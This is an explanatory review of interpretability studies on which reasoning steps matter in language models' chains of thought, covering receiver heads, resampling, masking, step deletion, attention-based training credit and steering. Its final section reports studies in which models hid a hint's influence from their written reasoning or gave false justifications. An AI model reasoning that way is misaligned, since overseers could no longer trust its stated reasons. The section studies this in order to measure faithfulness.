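In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an openly released 1,920-head model that learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1. They picked ten competition-style mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect chain, giving 20 chains that averaged 144 sentences. A language model sorted the sentences by function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, checking, or expressing doubt and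 backtracking.

**Resampling** measures how much a sentence changes the final answer. The researchers cut the trace just before the sentence and had the model write the rest 100 times, starting with a new sentence each time. They also had it continue 100 times from the original sentence. They then compared the two sets of final answers using the KL divergence, which is 0 when both sets have the same proportions of each answer. For example, if there is only one wrong answer and the model is right 90% of the time with the sentence and 50% without it, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. They counted only replacements with a clearly different meaning, because rephrasing a sentence does little to test its effect.

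**Receiver heads** are attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. To identify them, researchers averaged each head's attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later sentences at least four away. They then computed the kurtosis of each head's scores, which is high when most scores are close together and a few are far out. The heads with the highest kurtosis are the receiver heads, and a sentence's receiver score is the average attention it gets from them.

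**Masking** blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, without changing the text. The researchers measured how much this altered the model's predictions for each token of each later sentence. Masking aims to isolate a sentence's direct effect, whereas resampling also captures its effects through the sentences it leads the model to write.

### What the three measures found

When sentences were resampled, those that planned or backtracked affected the answer more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. A calculation often follows almost automatically from the plan before it, so replacing the calculation changes little. Calculations had the largest effect under an older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. That method undervalues a plan whose benefit appears only after the model has carried it out. Bogdan and colleagues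 found the same resampling pattern in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Receiver heads were fairly stable across problems. Kurtosis scores from one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with scores from the other half, so a head that concentrates its attention in one problem tends to do so in others. "Receiver" describes how a head spreads its attention on these traces, and many heads also have other functions. Receiver heads attended most to planning, backtracking and checking sentences and least to calculations.

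The table shows how well the three measures agreed about individual sentences. Each figure is a rank correlation averaged over the 20 traces.

| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver score and resampled effect on later sentences | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Receiver score and masking effect on later sentences | 0.19 | 0.10–0.28 |
| Masking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 |
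| Masking and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27–0.40 |

The relationships are consistent but weak. Receiver scores correlated positively with resampling in 18 of the 20 traces, and masking correlated positively with resampling in 19. If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.22 means that when two sentences differ in receiver score, the one with the higher score also has the larger resampled effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that attention carries some information about importance, but far too little to identify the important sentences in a particular trace. The 0.22 correlation is with effects on later sentences, not on the final answer.

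Some of the weakness of the correlation between resampling and masking comes from the methods. Resampling is noisy with 100 runs, and it becomes unreliable when only a few replacements differ in meaning. Repeating the resampling and correlating the two sets of results would show how high any correlation with it could go. Masking gives the model an input unlike anything in its training, and because the rest of the text stays in place, later sentences may still contain what the masked one said.

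### Agreement among random heads

Bogdan and colleagues also asked whether different receiver heads attend to the same sentences. Among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, the average correlation between two heads' scores was 0.60. They treat this agreement as consistent with some sentences being important and these heads attending to them. But the correlation among randomly chosen heads was already 0.45, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on selecting heads with high kurtosis.

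Position in the trace could produce agreement of this kind. Late in a trace, a head's attention is spread over more sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences, but these are also closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. Both effects apply to every head, whatever its function. The researchers found no sign that position invalidated their results, but they didn't correct for it beyond ignoring the nearest sentences. They also used raw weights, so a line break that acts as an attention sink could raise the score of the sentence that contains it.

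Removing receiver heads gives more direct evidence that they matter. Bogdan and colleagues compared this with removing other heads from the same layers, using 32 problems on which the intact model was right 64.1% of the time.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads (%) | Accuracy without other heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| 512 | 27.7 | 37.3 |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The gap at 512 heads is statistically significant, but 512 is more than a quarter of the model's heads. The result supports the claim that receiver heads contribute more to solving these problems than other heads do. It doesn't show that the sentences they attend to are important, because the experiment removes everything the heads do at every position.

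Bogdan and colleagues also ran the same traces through the base Qwen model, which hadn't learned to reason at length. The sentences that attracted the most attention got 1.8 times as much from the reasoning model's receiver heads as from the base model's. The difference didn't appear in the Llama model, so it's unclear whether reasoning training creates such heads.

### "19 bits or 20?"

One trace shows what each measure adds. In it, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasons that five hexadecimal digits at four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits.

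In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead. It gets 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and concludes that the answer is 19. Then it points out the conflict with its earlier answer, rechecks the arithmetic and suggests that leading zeros don't count.

Resampling showed a turning point at sentence 13. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply. The researchers list five alternatives that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. The two that led to the right answer both set out to convert the number, while the three that failed included one that looked at the first digit's binary form. Forcing an immediate answer after each sentence did not reveal the turning point.

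Receiver heads divided the trace into stages, such as setting up the conversion and checking it. Masking the doubt in sentence 12 affected the discrepancy the model notices at sentence 43 and the explanation at sentence 66. Masking also linked the decimal total in sentence 32 to its later verification. However, sentence 33 repeats that total, so masking sentence 32 doesn't hide the number, and the measured effect may understate how much the model needed it. The resampling result is good evidence that the answer depended on writing sentence 13. The links between sentences give a plausible account of one trace, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

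### Taking a step out of the text

Other researchers delete steps outright. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove each step in turn and record how the probability of every later step changes. They then fit a linear model:

log probability of step t = γ_t + Σ β_τt × (1 if step τ is present, 0 if not)

The sum runs over the earlier steps, and a similar sum covers the parts of the question. The coefficient β_τt is the importance of step τ for step t. On grade-school mathematics problems, these scores matched the models' behaviour up to 15–30% better than Bogdan and colleagues' masking did, depending on the model. The method keeps the later text as the model first wrote it, so it can't show that the model would have reasoned differently.

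Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the smallest set of steps that still leads a model to the right answer. They removed steps in an order set by gradients, in an order chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro from reading the text, or in random order. Across five models and two sets of mathematics problems, the gradient order left 18–31% of the steps, Gemini's order 31–43% and the random order 22–33%. Gemini's order left more steps than the random order in all ten comparisons, and the gradient order left fewer in nine. A reader's judgement of which steps mattered may therefore be badly wrong, even when it looks sensible. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also found that steps with a large effect are fairly rare and that a language model reading the text fails to identify them precisely.

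Nikankin and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the models' internal vectors to tell needed steps from removable ones. It was right at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for Gemini and 50% for guessing. The labels came from the gradient method, which could favour a classifier with access to the model's internals, so the researchers repeated the test with other labels. The vectors at a step contain only information from that step and earlier text, so the signal exists before the model has written the steps that will use it. However, this test doesn't show that attention patterns display the signal.

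### Heads that look back from the answer

Researchers can also study which parts of the reasoning a model attends to as it writes its final answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, examined three smaller models distilled from R1 and found heads, mainly in the middle layers, that attend strongly from the answer to the reasoning. As the model writes its answer, the attention of these heads often moves through the reasoning in order and tends to stop near words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the model begins to check its work or try something else.

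Total attention to the reasoning is a misleading way to find such heads, because the reasoning is so long. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 reasoning tokens and 100 question tokens, the reasoning gets 91% of it. Zhang and colleagues found early-layer heads that do nearly this, attending broadly to punctuation and prepositions. These heads rank highly because the text is long, not because they select anything in it.

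Zhang and colleagues suggest using the middle-layer heads to debug wrong answers. In one problem, the correct result was 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model dropped the −24 and wrote "C is 0", where C is the constant term. At this phrase, a heatmap averaged across heads showed attention mostly to nearby words. But one of the middle-layer heads put about five times the average weight on an earlier remark that 0r³ "is just 0, so we can ignore that". They conclude that the model confused the r³ term, which had vanished, with the constant.

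A simpler explanation is that the model had already written the simplified expression as 6r² − 4r, which has no constant, before it wrote "C is 0". Given that expression, C is 0, and the mistake happened earlier, when the model dropped the −24. The heatmap shows only that this head attended to the remark about 0r³. Masking that remark and checking whether the model still wrote "C is 0" would help decide between the two explanations.

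Their intervention is stronger evidence that answers depend on reasoning. They applied activation patching to pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does, replacing the vector at the decisive token of the reasoning. This moved the output by up to about half the difference between the two answers. The effect faded in the same middle layers where a change at the end of the answer began to matter, which suggests that attention carried the information from the reasoning to the answer in those layers. The pairs are short and artificial, and the researchers aligned their wording, so they are weak evidence about which step matters in a long proof.

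### Attention as a training signal

Attention can be useful in training even if it is only loosely related to a token's importance. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Usually every token in a solution gets the same credit, whether it was decisive or routine. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) used attention to decide which tokens should get more credit.

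The researchers split the heads of Qwen3-4B-Base by how far back they look on average. In the short-range heads, attention stays on nearby tokens within a familiar phrase and reaches further back when a new phrase begins. In the long-range heads, a few tokens keep receiving attention from text that comes 10 to 100 tokens later. The researchers call the tokens at the start of a new phrase "preplan" tokens and the ones that keep receiving attention "anchors". An anchor coincided with or followed a preplan peak 52.5% of the time, against 36.9% for randomly placed peaks. The long-range heads also favoured many of the same tokens as Bogdan and colleagues' receiver heads.

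One test of whether anchors matter replaced one token with another likely candidate and let the model continue. The new text shared fewer content words with the original when the replaced token was an anchor (an overlap of 0.534, against 0.631 when it was not), and this held in 87% of trials. Some of the difference may come from uncertainty, because anchors often sit beside preplan peaks, which fall where the model is less certain what to write next. A fairer test would compare tokens at which the model was equally uncertain.

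One comparison in the training experiment partly addresses this by giving extra credit to uncertain tokens. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a number puzzle and an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five mathematics tests.

| Tokens that receive extra credit | Number puzzle (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 39.6 |
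| Most uncertain | 57.7 | 40.1 |
| Preplan tokens and anchors | 63.1 | 43.2 |
| Lowest-ranked by the same attention measures | – | 32.5 |

Attention was the better guide in both tests, and rewarding the tokens it ranked lowest was harmful. On the puzzle, though, random credit accounts for 2.4 of the 10.5 points gained. Li and colleagues treat attention as a filter for finding influential positions and say that it is not an unbiased explanation of the reasoning.

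Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, used attention to shorten reasoning. They asked three language models to label each step of some easy problems as essential or redundant, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They then scored each step by the attention its tokens received from the final solution, divided by the step's length to avoid the length bias that Zhang and colleagues found. Most heads did no better than chance, but in the best head, an essential step scored higher than a redundant one in 95% of pairs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

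These figures measure agreement with readers, and Nikankin and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust readers' judgments about a chain. Nie and colleagues therefore also ran a removal test on harder problems. Deleting the 30% of steps with the highest scores reduced accuracy, while deleting the lowest 30% had little effect. This shows that the scores track something the answer needs, but a step that states the answer outright could also score highly, and deleting it would reduce accuracy simply by removing the answer. Nikankin and colleagues excluded such steps from their search.

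Nie and colleagues started from an existing training method that gives shorter correct answers a larger reward, and used the attention scores to adjust the credit for each step. The table shows averages over six mathematics tests.

| Training | 1.5 billion: accuracy (%) | 1.5 billion: tokens | 7 billion: accuracy (%) | 7 billion: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.5 | 8,005 | 70.2 | 6,561 |
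| Length reward only | 62.2 | 4,046 | 73.7 | 4,233 |
| Length reward with attention scores | 61.8 | 3,114 | 73.1 | 2,922 |

The smaller model's solutions became 61% shorter and its accuracy rose by 7.3 points, though the length reward alone raised accuracy slightly more. Adding attention shortened solutions by a further 23% for the smaller model and 31% for the larger, but lowered accuracy by about half a point.

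Researchers have since begun to treat attention scores as reliable evidence of which steps matter. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) identifies influential sentences by how strongly receiver heads attend to them, although receiver-head scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with resampling results in the original study. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) instead assigns credit by changing the model's parameters and measuring how its confidence in the answer shifts, which tests dependence directly.

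### Heads that encode correctness and heads that change the answer

A head's output can also contain information that the model does not use. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) asked three models to answer mathematics questions without working and recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt. For each head, they subtracted the average output on questions the model went on to get wrong from the average on questions it got right, which gave a "correctness direction". Most heads' outputs contained some information about whether the answer would be right.

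Adding this direction to a head's output rarely helped. An earlier method picks the heads from which a classifier can best predict the property of interest, and on a set of competition problems it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6%. Dutta and colleagues instead chose heads by their effect on the first word of the answer. If Δp is the difference between the first-word probabilities on successful and failed questions, and W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into vocabulary scores, the score for head h is

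s_h = (W_Uᵀ Δp) · (W_O σ_h θ_h)

Here θ_h is the head's correctness direction, σ_h is how much its output normally varies along that direction, and W_O is its output matrix. A head scores highly if shifting its output along θ_h favours the first words that tend to precede correct answers.

Steering the eight highest-scoring heads in the last layers raised Llama's accuracy on the competition problems to 45.0%, compared with 41.1% for eight random heads from the same layers and 39.7% for the chosen heads steered in a random direction. The gain on grade-school problems was much larger, from 65.0% to 83.7%, and a single head accounted for 10 points of it. Reversing the direction lowered accuracy on the grade-school problems to 46.8%.

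These controls show that steering a few heads can change the answer, while many other heads only encode whether it will be right. They don't show that the model normally relies on those few heads, because steering adds a signal that the model didn't produce. Steering seems to help by getting the model to work the problem out. Successful answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and the steered models wrote short derivations despite the instruction to answer directly. Forcing the first word to be "To", with no steering, would show how much of the gain comes from that word alone. Dutta and colleagues studied one position before any reasoning began, so their result applies to attention between steps only by analogy. A head that attends to a decisive step may have no influence on the answer, just as a head that encodes correctness may have none.

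### Whether a step states the true reason

Attention experiments show that a model attended to a step, and when combined with masking, deletion or resampling, they can show that later text or the answer depended on it. None of them tests whether the step is faithful, meaning that it gives the true reason, or merely plausible. In the "19 bits" trace, resampling shows that the plan to convert to decimal improved the model's chances. It doesn't show why the model wrote that plan, or whether the doubt about leading zeros in the previous sentence contributed to it.

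To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers run the model with and without a hint in the question. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Wei and colleagues cite several such studies in which models left the hint out of their written reasoning or constructed elaborate false justifications for a wrong answer that the hint had suggested. The final answer might attend strongly to the steps of a false justification, and deleting those steps might even change the answer, since the model reads its own text like any other input. Both measures would then mark the steps as important, although the steps give the wrong reason for the answer.

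How often this happens seems to vary with the model and the task. Wei and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which larger models relied less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones, and a 2025 study in which reasoning became more faithful on harder problems. One explanation is that a model can answer an easy question without the written steps but needs them for a hard one.
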